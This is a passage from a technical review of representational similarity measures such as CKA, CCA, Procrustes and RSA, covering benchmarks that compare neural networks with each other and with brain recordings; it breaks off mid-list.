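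If two networks each use one direction for each feature, with these shares, the easy feature contributes 100 times as much as the hard one to the numerator of CKA and 10 times as much to the Procrustes sum. This kind of imbalance affected RSA comparisons in practice. Networks trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on the same set of hard features resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy features.

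The order of learning causes part of the gap, since training the hard feature first narrowed it. The rest seems to arise because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways that no linear map relates. The bias isn't universal, as some convolutional networks with shortcut connections gave more variance to shape than to colour even though they learned colour faster.

Variance still affects what new readouts learn. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on these representations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy feature. A measure that weights signals by variance may therefore indicate what a new readout would learn first but misrepresent what the network's existing outputs use.

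Networks can score high on every common similarity measure and still differ in how their units are organised. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits, some with an extra objective that made units specialise in single digits. CKA was 0.976 both between ordinary networks and between ordinary and specialised ones, and RSA and Procrustes scores didn't differ significantly between the two comparisons. But when the comparison was based on how the units' response patterns cluster, similarity was 0.96 between ordinary networks and only 0.50 between ordinary and specialised ones. On heavily blurred images, the ordinary networks were 32% accurate and the specialised ones 28%. The similarity scores came from unblurred images, so they couldn't guarantee similar behaviour on blurred ones.

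### What usable information proves

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* defines both kinds of similarity by what a chosen family of readouts can extract. A representation's usable information for a task is how much the best readout in the family reduces prediction loss, compared with the best guess made without the representation. The choice of family matters because a representation can contain information that those readouts can't extract. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. The encrypted data contain all the information needed for the calculation, but they look like noise to a simple readout.

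Two representations are functionally similar for a task if neither adds usable information about the task once we have the other. They are representationally similar if the same holds when the task is to reconstruct the input. The paper proves that representational similarity implies functional similarity for every task whose answer depends only on the input. If a map s turns the first representation into the second without loss, and a readout h solves the task from the second, then applying s and then h solves it from the first. This combined readout must belong to the family of allowed readouts. Linear maps, for instance, meet this condition because applying one after another gives a linear map.

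The converse is false, because two networks can solve the same task while keeping different details that are irrelevant to it. Similarity on a detailed task implies similarity on any coarser version of that task. Consistent with this, networks trained on 100 classes of photographs were generally more similar functionally when the task was to sort the images into 20 broader groups.

Braun and colleagues' statement that identical representations can support different functions is consistent with the proof, because they mean the function a network computes with its existing output weights. Two networks with the same hidden layer but different output weights compute different functions, although the same readouts are available to both.

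The proof covers only exact equivalence, but real scores fall along a range. In 12,459 comparisons between layers, the chance that one layer could replace another with at least 95% of the original accuracy approached 1 as representational similarity approached its maximum. Such replacements were often possible at low similarity too. The paper also proposes that CKA and RSA estimate how well a rotation with scaling can reconstruct one representation from another. Among fully connected networks, this reconstruction score accounted for 94% of the variance in CKA and 91% in RSA. This relationship is an empirical correlation, unlike the exact identity that links CKA to random readouts.

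Two systems with a nearly perfect similarity score may still differ in what can be read out of them, depending on where the remaining variance lies. System V has only one unit, which responds to the object. The paper's symmetric score, the lower of the two regression scores, is 0.9 for X and V. A readout of either system can distinguish dogs from cars, but no readout of V can distinguish day from night.

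## Which measures recover relations between networks that are known in advance?

Because there is no external criterion for a good similarity score, researchers test whether measures reproduce relations between networks or layers that are already known. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) describe two sources of such relations in *ReSi*. Researchers can create them, for example by training some networks on correct labels and others on random ones, and then require higher scores within each group than between groups. They can also derive them from behaviour, on the view that networks whose outputs differ more should get lower similarity scores.

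Both kinds of test rest on an assumption about which differences matter. A measure can therefore fail because the assumption is wrong.

### Matching layers across training runs

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, starting from different random weights. For each layer of one network, they picked the most similar layer of another, and counted the choice as correct if both layers had the same position in the architecture. There were nine candidate layers, so guessing would be right 11% of the time.

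| Measure | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression, both directions added | 45.4% |
| CKA's numerator without normalisation | 22.2% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.2 times the median distance | 80.6% |
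| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.8 times the median distance | 99.3% |

The test did not include Procrustes or PLS. Linear CKA scored 99% and its unnormalised numerator scored 22%, although the only difference between them is that CKA ignores isotropic scaling. Without normalisation, a layer with large activations gets high similarity scores with every layer it is compared to.

The CCA family did about as well as guessing, and the mean correlation did much worse. Layer width probably contributes to this. The first layers have 16 filters at each of 32 × 32 positions, or about 16,000 units, while the last hidden layer has 64. If we compare a layer with random patterns over n stimuli, the expected mean squared canonical correlation is p/(n − 1), where p is the larger of the two widths. With the 50,000 training images, that is about 0.33 for the widest layers and 0.001 for the last one. Wide layers therefore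 have a higher chance level, whatever the networks learned. Regression has the same chance level when the wide layer is the predictor.

Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten transformers trained to translate English into German. Each had 12 sublayers of equal width, and the comparison used 75,804 word fragments, so no layer had an advantage from its width. Guessing would be right 8% of the time. They recorded the activations at four points in each sublayer:

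| Measure | After normalisation | After rescaling each unit | After attention or feed-forward step | After adding to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 87.8% | 87.8% | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| Linear regression | 78.1% | 83.7% | 76.0% | 36.9% |
| Linear CKA | 78.6% | 95.6% | 86.0% | 73.6% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 | 92.3% | 96.5% | 89.1% | 98.1% |

All the measures now did far better than guessing, and CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points. Linear CKA and regression did worst on the residual stream. This may be because each sublayer only adds to the stream, so the stream's highest-variance directions change little from one sublayer to the next, and measures that weight directions by variance distinguish neighbouring sublayers poorly.

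A measure therefore does better at layer matching if it is sensitive to whatever recurs across training runs and differs between layers. In the convolutional networks, that includes the large principal components, which CCA can't weight more heavily than small ones. The result is good evidence that variance helps to identify a layer, but it doesn't show that variance matters for what the layer does.

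A measure could even pass by comparing only the layers' singular values. If every layer had its own characteristic spectrum, those values would be enough to match layers, even if their patterns over stimuli were unrelated.

### Do separate training runs learn the same thing?

The choice of measure has changed whether networks trained from different random weights appear similar in their intermediate layers. According to Kornblith and colleagues, work by Raghu and colleagues in 2017 and by Wang and colleagues in 2018 suggested that these layers have little in common. Wang and colleagues searched for groups of units in two networks that could reproduce each other through linear combinations, and found only very small groups in the intermediate layers.

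Kornblith and colleagues instead found consistent correspondences when they used CKA, even between different architectures. When they made a network deeper, the new layers seemed to fit between the old ones. Wider networks were more similar to each other, and CKA approached 1 as the width grew. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, had similar early layers, and both were much less similar to untrained networks.

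A test that doesn't use CKA supports one of their findings. In a network with each layer repeated eight times, CKA showed that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. Kornblith and colleagues then trained a classifier on each layer's activations. Its accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which confirmed that the later layers were adding little.

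The two results are not necessarily in conflict. A correct match means only that the corresponding layer is the most similar candidate. CKA can also be high when only a few high-variance directions agree, such as the ten or so that matched in the last hidden layer. So Wang and colleagues could be right that most units have no close linear counterpart, even if Kornblith and colleagues are right that the dominant geometry recurs.

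### Changing the seed and deleting components

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, judge measures by their sensitivity and specificity, as statisticians judge tests. A measure should respond to changes that affect behaviour, but not to changes that have no effect on it.

The first test of specificity used five pairs of BERT models, which are transformer language models, here with 12 layers of 768 units. The models in each pair differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights and other random choices in training. Under projection-weighted CCA, layer 7 of one model was closer to every other layer of the same model than to layer 7 of its partner. CKA did better, since under it layer 7 was closer to the partner's layer 7 than to layers 4 and 10 of the same model. Procrustes was in between and distinguished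 a change of layer from a change of seed once the layers were four or five apart.

This is consistent with CCA's success at matching transformer layers, because all the candidates in that test came from the other network. A measure can rank them correctly while placing all of them further away than any layer of the same network. Ding and colleagues suggest that the layers of one network preserve many of the same unimportant components, which differ between random initialisations, and that CCA gives those components too much weight.

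For the sensitivity test, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, until the distance from the original exceeded the typical distance between two models trained with different seeds. They also trained a linear classifier (a probe) to tell positive from negative film reviews from the remaining components. With all the components, the probe was 80% accurate; guessing would give 50%.

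| Measure | Components deleted before it registers a change | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The running example shows the same order. If we delete the lighting signal from system X and compare the remainder with the original, linear CKA is 0.99, the Procrustes cosine is 0.95, and the mean canonical correlation is 0.5, counting the missing direction as a correlation of zero.

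Ding and colleagues then replaced these intuitive tests with a more general one. They collected many representations, took the one most accurate on some task as the reference, and checked whether representations farther from the reference also differed more from it in accuracy. The table gives the Spearman rank correlations.

| What varies | Task | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
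| BERT: seed and layer | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT: seed and layer | Probe: film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT: seed and deleted components | Probe: film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT: seed for fine-tuning | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| BERT: seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
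| BERT: seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Image network: seed and layer | Probe: CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| Image network: seed | Corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

(They could not compute projection-weighted CCA for the image networks, which had more units than stimuli.)

Procrustes never came last in a language test, and its average over those tests (0.58) was slightly higher than those of CKA (0.56) and projection-weighted CCA (0.54). CKA did best when the layer varied, because depth changes the dominant geometry, and CCA did best when small components disappeared.

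The fine-tuning result undermines the specificity test because it shows that a measure sensitive to the seed is sometimes responding to a real difference in behaviour. The 100 models in that comparison started from the same pretrained BERT and performed similarly on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the misleading pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures partly detected these differences from the ordinary sentences alone.

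When both pretraining and fine-tuning varied, no measure did well. Ding and colleagues offered those comparisons as a challenge for future measures.

### Agreement with the behaviour of image classifiers

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared 19 image networks, some of them untrained, on 20 datasets that ranged from silhouettes of familiar objects to faces and flowers. For each dataset, they trained a linear readout on each network's activations, usually from the layer before the output. They measured how closely two networks' readouts agreed on individual predictions, including mistakes, rather than comparing overall accuracy. They then correlated this agreement with eight measures of representational similarity.

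They also tested how well each measure separates trained from untrained networks. The statistic d′ is the difference between the average similarity within groups and the average similarity between groups, divided by the spread of the similarities. A d′ near zero means the within-group and between-group similarities overlap almost completely.

| Measure | Correlation with behaviour | d′, trained against untrained |
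|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 | 3.73 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 | – |
| RSA | 0.53 | – |
| Ridge regression, both directions averaged | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| CCA | 0.22 | 0.57 |

Bo and colleagues attribute regression's poor result to its flexibility. Regression could predict the activations of untrained networks from those of trained ones so well that even the score averaged over both directions was high.

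The two columns are not independent evidence. Untrained networks behave very differently from trained ones, so a measure that separates the two groups will also correlate with behaviour. The table would be more informative if it gave the correlations among trained networks alone.

The test's choice of readout also favours some measures. Harvey and colleagues showed that CKA is an average agreement between linear readouts, and that Procrustes distance limits how far such readouts can differ. Both measures would therefore be expected to do reasonably well at predicting whether linear readouts agree. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that a different readout, such as one that uses only a few units, could change the results and make individual units matter more.

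CCA may have had a further disadvantage because the layer before the output has 4,096 units in AlexNet and VGG16, and CCA needs many more images than units to be informative.

The ranking changes when measures are judged by how well they separate families of architectures. Among the measures that Bo and colleagues tried, soft matching, which is sensitive to rotations, best separated convolutional networks from transformers, with a d′ of 1.61. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) reports a d′ of 3.95 for RSA, 3.59 for soft matching, 3.03 for Procrustes and 2.02 for linear regression for the separation of model families. It concludes that measures that preserve geometry discriminate best.

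It isn't clear that a measure should get credit for telling architectures apart. In the study by Bo and colleagues, behavioural comparisons separated architectures with a d′ of at most 0.61, but separated trained from untrained networks with a d′ of at least 1.68. A measure with few invariances can distinguish architectures by features that have little effect on what the networks do. That is useful for identifying a network's origin, but it could mislead someone who takes a low score to mean different behaviour.

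### Six tests on graphs, language and images

ReSi is the broadest of these benchmarks, with 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets. Besides image and language models, it includes graph networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. Klabunde and colleagues ran six tests:

1. Does similarity fall as the difference in two networks' accuracy grows?
2. Does it fall as their outputs diverge on individual stimuli?
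3. Can the measure group networks by how many of their training labels were random?
4. Can it group them by how much they rely on a shortcut, such as a coloured dot that gives away an image's class?
5. Can it group them by how much the training data were altered, for example with noise?
6. Within one network, are layers less similar the further apart they are?

The benchmark omits PLS and plain CCA but includes the eigenspace overlap score, which compares the subspaces that two representations span. This score equals the mean squared canonical correlation when the columns are centred and both representations have the same number of independent units. The table averages the published results for graph networks over ten combinations of dataset and architecture (nine for altered data). The columns for outputs and layer order contain rank correlations, and the others contain the area under the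 precision–recall curve, which is 1 for perfect grouping and about 0.29 for random scores.

| Measure | Outputs | Random labels | Shortcuts | Altered data | Layer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenspace overlap (CCA) | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| SVCCA | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Linear regression | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Procrustes, scaled to equal size | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
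| Linear CKA | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The CCA-type score orders the layers almost perfectly but groups networks by random labels barely better than chance. Both results fit Ding and colleagues' explanation that small components persist from layer to layer within a network but differ between networks trained from different seeds. These components help the score order the layers of one network, but they hide what different networks share.

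The random-label test, though, makes the questionable assumption that networks trained on random labels resemble each other more than they resemble networks trained on correct ones. Morcos and colleagues had found that even networks that memorise the same random labels resemble each other less than correctly trained networks do. In the graph experiments, each seed also produced a different set of random labels, so the networks had memorised different things, and a measure could lose points for correctly rating them as dissimilar.

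The advantage in ordering layers doesn't carry over to all architectures. Projection-weighted CCA had a correlation of 1.00 when ordering the layers of a BERT model, but only 0.11 on the image network ResNet18. Linear CKA scored 0.96 and 0.87 on the same two networks. The image layers had too many units for some of the measures, so Klabunde and colleagues had to treat image positions as extra stimuli and use only a sample of them, an approach they call suboptimal.

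No measure or invariance class did best throughout. Across all the tests, linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Procrustes consistently ranked in the top half. The CCA family did worse overall than the measures based on fitted maps, tables of similarities or nearest neighbours, and SVCCA did not stand out.

Jaccard similarity, the same overlap between lists of nearest neighbours that Cain used, was the best measure for images. Klabunde and colleagues defined the neighbours by cosine similarity, so the measure ignores rotations and isotropic scaling. Linear CKA ignores them too, so these invariances can't explain the difference in rank. Jaccard similarity depends only on close neighbours, while linear CKA depends mostly on the directions with the most variance.

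Isotropic scaling made a large difference for Procrustes. On GraphSAGE, a graph network, Procrustes had a correlation of 0.63 with differences in output when the representations were scaled to equal size, and −0.18 when they were not. But the unscaled version was better at grouping BERT models by random labels, scoring 0.86 against 0.49 for the scaled version. The size of the activations evidently carried information about memorisation in BERT but interfered with the comparison in GraphSAGE.

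The BERT result also shows a weakness of tests based on grouping, which is that a measure can do well without comparing how two networks represent the same stimulus. It only has to detect some property that the training conditions changed. One of the 24 measures computes a single number for each network, the average cosine between its activation vectors and their mean, and subtracts one network's number from the other's. This measure scored 0.96 at grouping BERT models by random labels, while linear CKA scored 0.59.

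### Adding more layers

Most of these comparisons use one layer from each network. Khandaita and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, extend CKA to several layers at once and test the result on ReSi and on Ding and colleagues' challenge set. Their method borrows from the theory of random walks:

1. For each layer, compute the centred table of similarities between stimuli.
2. Rescale it and add a constant, so that every row is a list of probabilities for stepping from one stimulus to another.
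3. Multiply the tables of the chosen layers, which describes a walk that takes one step in each layer.
4. Compare the products for the two networks in the same way as CKA.

The constant from step 2 disappears when CKA centres the tables again, so the method is equivalent to multiplying the layers' centred similarity tables before comparing them. It still ignores rotations and isotropic scaling of every layer, so any improvement over CKA comes from the added layers and not from a change in invariance.

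On the challenge set, the new measure's rank correlation with accuracy on antonyms was 0.41, compared with 0.24 for Procrustes, the best of the older measures. For sentences with numbers, it was 0.20, compared with 0.12 for CKA. On ReSi, the new measure raised the correlation with differences in accuracy from −0.06 to 0.43 for BERT, and from 0.48 to 0.58 for SmolLM2, a newer language model. But for differences in BERT's outputs, the new measure scored 0.40, lower than ordinary CKA at 0.48.

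Khandaita and Gerken also found that the best choice of layers depends on the test. Layers spread across the network worked best for the accuracy test, and the deepest layers worked best for the output test. Someone comparing two new networks would have to choose the layers without a known answer to guide them.

A second variant multiplies a single layer's table by itself. This squares the sums of squares along every direction, so the large directions dominate even more than in CKA. For systems X and Y, two steps lower the score from 0.35 to 0.07. For ResNet18, this variant had the best correlation with accuracy differences, but its 0.38 was only slightly above ordinary CKA's 0.36. Each correlation comes from 45 pairs of ten networks, which is too few to draw a conclusion from such a small difference.

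## Which transformations should be ignored when a model is compared with a brain?

We can record every unit in an artificial network, without noise, for as many stimuli as we like, but brain recordings are noisy, don't capture every neuron and cover a limited number of stimuli. Brains also differ from one another. Researchers disagree about which transformations a comparison with a brain should ignore. One recent proposal is to use the differences between individual brains to determine them.

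### What a recording leaves out

Electrodes usually record from a few hundred neurons at most. A primate's primary visual cortex (V1) alone has about 35 million, according to an estimate that Han, Poggio and Cheung cite in *System Identification of Neural Systems* (2023). Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain, but each voxel pools the activity of a great many neurons.

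Sampling neurons deletes columns of the activation matrix, and blurring averages them. Neither operation is invertible, so neither belongs to any of the groups of transformations that the five measures ignore. Suppose we record systems X and Y from the four-photograph example with one voxel each, and each voxel sums its system's two units. The voxels respond with 3u₁ + u₂ and u₁ + 2u₂, which have a correlation of 5/√50, or 0.71. CCA gave the full systems a perfect score but gives the blurred recordings 0.71.

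Measures based on similarities between stimuli tolerate sampling better. Bertram and colleagues compared small groups of neurons from the mouse retina and visual cortex with the full recordings they came from. RSA and CKA scores stayed near their maximum when the groups were chosen at random, but also when the neurons came from only a few clusters of similar cells. A high score therefore doesn't show that a sample includes all the kinds of neurons in an area.

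Individuals also differ in ways that rule out an exact match between units. Thobani and colleagues note in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* that the number of neurons in the human neocortex can vary up to twofold between people. Even the number of areas that researchers can identify by function varies.

### The noise ceiling

A neuron's response to the same photograph changes from trial to trial, and no model can predict the random part. Suppose the repeatable part of the response has variance S across stimuli, and the noise on each trial has variance N. Averaging n trials reduces the noise variance to N/n, so a perfect model explains

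S / (S + N/n)

of the variance in the averaged response. This limit is the noise ceiling. If the noise variance is four times the signal variance, the ceiling is 0.43 with three trials per stimulus and 0.93 with fifty. Researchers divide a model's R² by the ceiling to estimate how much of the repeatable response the model explains.

Thobani and colleagues use this correction for human brain scans with three trials per image. For mice, with 50 trials per stimulus, they split the trials into halves and fit the map separately on each half. They correlate the predictions from one half with the responses in the other, then divide the correlation by the square root of the product of the predictions' reliability and the responses' reliability. This also corrects for the noise that enters the fitted weights.

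The correction for human scans accounts only for noise in the target. When a brain is the predictor, noise in its recordings also lowers the score, and Thobani and colleagues describe correcting for this as a major open challenge. The problem affects every comparison between two brains and every prediction of a network from a brain.

A noise ceiling also doesn't account for differences between individuals. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose a test that does, which a model passes if it resembles a brain as closely as other brains do.

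The result depends on how we measure the agreement between brains. Suppose each person's response is the sum of a shared signal and an individual part, which includes noise and has the same variance as the signal. Two people's responses then have a correlation of 0.5. The average response of nine people has a correlation of 0.67 with a tenth person's, because averaging reduces the individual parts. A model that contained exactly the shared signal would reach 0.71, higher than both, without capturing anything specific to any individual.

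### Linear maps, geometry or single units

The case for linear regression is that individuals differ, so a model needs some flexibility to predict more than one of them. The objection is that this flexibility lets very different models do equally well. Han and colleagues scored a range of convolutional networks and transformers on Brain-Score's recordings, and the scores had standard deviations of only 0.021 for V2, 0.023 for V4 and 0.016 for IT. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, examined which visual features drive the predictions for IT and concluded that accurate prediction is a poor measure of alignment.

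RSA and CKA compare geometry, so their scores also depend on how strongly each system represents each feature, which differs between networks and brains. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well*, found that fitting the networks' representations to human IT improved the match by 124%. The two positions differ mainly on whether to count the mismatch before fitting.

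Two systems can also have similar geometry because of confounds in the images. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* demonstrates that such confounds can produce high RSA scores between systems that classify objects in qualitatively different ways.

Soft matching is the strictest of the three approaches because it pairs individual units and does not ignore rotations. Its supporters argue that a model of the brain should reproduce the tuning of real neurons. But if two animals' neurons don't match one to one, a perfect model of one animal would fail the test on the other.

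### Letting other animals set the standard

Thobani and colleagues propose aligning models with brains using the same maps that align brains with each other. They define the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of functions that maps responses between individuals in a population as accurately as possible. One set is stricter than another if it is a proper subset of the other. For example, reorderings of units are stricter than linear maps.

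This makes the choice of what to ignore an empirical question. A comparison should ignore the differences between members of a species, and no others. The maps needn't be invertible, so they don't have to form one of the groups of transformations defined earlier.

The definition requires accuracy because the strictest class would otherwise contain almost no functions. It also has to require strictness, since any sufficiently flexible function would qualify without it, including functions that relate V1 in one animal to IT in another.

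Because nobody has enough data to search all possible classes, Thobani and colleagues tested a handful of familiar methods. A good candidate should predict responses in one individual from the same area in another (within-area predictivity). It should also keep different areas apart (specificity). They measured specificity with the silhouette score,

(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average dissimilarity between a recording and others from the same area, and b is the average dissimilarity to recordings from other areas. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, the score is 0.67. A method that is too strict finds everything dissimilar. If a rises to 0.8 and b to 0.95, the score falls to 0.16. A method that is too flexible finds everything similar, and with a = 0.15 and b = 0.3, the score is 0.5.

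### Why the activation function matters

The first test used a simulated population whose "animals" were copies of AlexNet trained without labels from different random seeds. Thobani and colleagues replaced the usual ReLU with softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), a smooth function that never quite reaches zero, and added noise like that of spiking neurons. They recorded responses to 10,000 photographs, fitted the maps on 80% and tested them on the rest.

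Ridge regression predicted the responses of intermediate layers only moderately well, even between corresponding layers of two copies of a model. But the two copies' inputs to the activation function were close to linearly related at every layer. The activation function made this relationship less linear, and the next layer's weights made it more linear again. Thobani and colleagues call this pattern zippering.

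A pair of units shows why a linear map fails. Suppose a unit in one copy receives input z and a unit in the other receives −z. Their outputs are 3.05 and 0.05 when z is 3, and 0.05 and 3.05 when z is −3. A straight line through these two cases predicts 2.40 for the second unit when z is 0, but its actual output is 0.69.

To avoid this error, Thobani and colleagues developed the Zippering Transform:

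1. Apply the inverse of softplus, ln(eʸ − 1), to the responses y of the first copy. This recovers the inputs.
2. Apply a fitted linear map to predict the inputs of the second copy.
3. Apply softplus to get the second copy's predicted responses.

This transform predicted responses much better than ridge regression. A seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns can learn far more complicated maps, but it did not do substantially better than the transform. The transform's accuracy therefore seems close to the highest possible between copies.

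It also had higher specificity than ridge regression, soft matching and RSA. Soft matching lost specificity because it found little similarity even between the same layer of two copies, so different layers could not score much lower. It also rated layer 2 as less similar to layer 3 than to layer 4. The seven-layer network could predict one layer from a different one too easily, which reduced its specificity, although it was still slightly more specific than ridge regression.

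Two copies of a model trained from different seeds differ mostly by a linear map of the inputs to their units, not of the outputs. Ordinary regression on the outputs misses the maps that relate the copies and allows many that never occur between them.

### Mice and people

The mouse data came from 31 animals that viewed 118 stimuli while electrodes recorded from six brain areas. Nobody knows the exact activation function of a mouse neuron, so Thobani and colleagues used an approximate version of their transform. It first rescales the firing rates to make them closer to normally distributed, and its last step is an exponential. The approximate transform predicted held-out animals best, followed by ridge regression. Soft matching again predicted them worst, and it also had the lowest specificity.

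The human data were fMRI responses to 1,000 photographs in seven visual areas. On these data, ridge regression did best, both at predicting one person's responses from another's and at distinguishing the areas. The transform came close but had no advantage, possibly because each voxel averages over so many neurons that the effect of the activation function disappears. Sparse regression, which is stricter than ridge and builds each prediction from few voxels, was less accurate and less specific.

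If we compare a model with a brain as we would compare two brains, we also have to fit the map in both directions. Doing so changed a result about topographic networks, whose units are arranged on a simulated cortical sheet and learn to respond similarly to their neighbours. In earlier work, regression from network to brain couldn't distinguish these networks from ordinary ones, while one-to-one matching favoured them. Thobani and colleagues found that regression from brain to network separated the models strongly, more so than soft matching, and favoured topographic networks with an intermediate spatial constraint.

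This agreement between regression and unit matching is good evidence for the topographic networks, but results from the reverse regression, which predicts the network from the brain, need careful interpretation. A network with fewer directions of substantial variance is easier to predict from any recording, as in the experiments by Kostousov and colleagues. A spatial constraint could reduce the number of such directions, so it would help to compare the networks' participation ratios.

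Thobani and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the method. Their definition of specificity assumes that we already know the boundaries between brain areas. They hope that with enough data, a search for the strictest accurate maps could reveal those boundaries instead. The simulated animals differed only in their random seeds and the order of their training data, which may not resemble the differences between real animals. The best of the few classes they compared may also be far from the strictest accurate class. They suspect that a better candidate would restrict the linear map to respect preferred axes, which would place it between regression and soft matching.

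### Conflicting results on the same brain scans

Wu and colleagues, who found that RSA and soft matching separate brain areas better than linear regression, used the same collection of brain scans as Thobani and colleagues but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. (They left out the CCA variants, because there were so many voxels relative to the number of images that the scores were inflated.)

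The choice of statistic is one possible reason. Wu and colleagues relied mainly on d′, which can be high even when the gap in similarity is small, if the scores vary little. Suppose soft matching gives similarities of 0.20 within areas and 0.15 between them, with a standard deviation of 0.01, while regression gives 0.6 and 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then d′ is 5 for soft matching and 2 for regression. Unlike d′, the silhouette score increases with the similarity within areas even if the gap stays the same. With dissimilarity defined as one minus similarity, it is 0.06 for soft matching and 0.33 for regression.

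This can't explain everything. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, a longer account by the same group, also ranked the measures by how well similarity falls with distance in the visual hierarchy. Soft matching did best among the methods that fit a map, whereas Thobani and colleagues found that ridge regression followed the hierarchy better than soft matching. The Wu group also used a different regression, ordinary least squares without a penalty, which is a serious handicap when the predictors are thousands of noisy voxels and there are at most 1,000 images.

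A third comparison gives regression some support. Acosta, Conwell and colleagues judged measures by how well they reflect cortical anatomy. They found that first-order measures, which relate the responses themselves rather than tables of similarities, best captured what is consistent across individuals.

The Wu group's solution is to combine measures. They turn each measure's scores into a graph that links similar areas, then repeatedly update each graph using the others, so that links that appear in several graphs become stronger. The combined score separated brain areas with a d′ of 21.45, almost five times that of the best single measure. Part of this gain probably comes from the updating itself, which tightens any clusters in the data.

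### Replacing the brain with a known network

With a real brain, we can't check whether the best-scoring model is the right one, so Han and colleagues used artificial networks in place of the brain. Six image networks with different designs each served as the target in turn: three convolutional networks, a recurrent network, a transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which mixes information across image patches with fully connected layers. The candidates included a network of the same design as the target but trained from a different seed, except for the MLP-Mixer, whose matching candidate had identical weights. They used 3,200 images of objects and recorded 3,000 units from each target layer.

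This is much easier than studying a brain because the recordings have no noise, they cover a larger share of the units than electrodes do, and the right answer is always among the candidates.

Ridge regression identified the right design for most target layers, but it failed for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and the recurrent network CORnet-S. For example, it matched layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, to CORnet-S. A neuroscientist who made this mistake would wrongly conclude that the target was recurrent. For several other layers, the right design scored highest, but not by a statistically significant margin.

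Linear CKA gave the right design the highest score for every target tested, although some wrong designs came close. The margins grew when Han and colleagues recorded all the units instead of 3,000 per layer.

They then removed the exact design from the candidates and tried the easier task of telling whether the target was convolutional or a transformer. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets. For CKA, the two groups' scores didn't differ significantly in one layer of VGG13, seven of ResNet34 and seven of a large vision transformer. For regression, they didn't differ significantly in three, six and one layers of the same targets. With only a few candidates from each group, a researcher could easily assign the target to the wrong group.

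Han and colleagues also found that AlexNet predicted recordings from monkeys about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. If even the right model would score little higher, regression scores can't be used to identify it. The zippering effect is one possible explanation, because the activation function limits linear prediction even between networks of the same design.

### Patterns across brain regions

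*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 image and video models with fMRI recordings from ten people who had watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. V-JEPA 2, a family of video models trained without labels, scored highest overall under both RSA and ridge regression, but for most brain regions several very different models did about as well. The best models matched or exceeded the agreement between pairs of people in almost every region under regression, but not under RSA. Whether a model passes the test that Feather and colleagues propose can therefore depend on the measure.

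Höfling and colleagues therefore added a second requirement. They used each brain region's responses in one person to predict every region in another person, and called the resulting list of scores the region's alignment pattern. V1, for example, should match the other person's V1 best and distant regions less well. They then computed an alignment pattern for a model layer and correlated it with the brain region's pattern. The brain patterns were consistent across people. For six regions, they also resembled the strength of anatomical connections, measured in 1,065 other people, more closely than chance would predict.

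Every model's patterns agreed less well with the brain's than the brain patterns agreed with each other. The V-JEPA models did especially badly and were ruled out as candidates for most regions. In regression, they predicted V1 and higher areas about equally well, which suggests that they contain many useful features without resembling any one region.

The correlation between two patterns doesn't depend on their overall level, so a model could have the right pattern while predicting every region poorly. Höfling and colleagues therefore require a model to do well on both the ordinary score and the pattern correlation.

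### Language models and strict controls

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, applied similar reasoning to recordings made while people listened to speech or watched films. To count as aligned, a language model's features had to meet four conditions:

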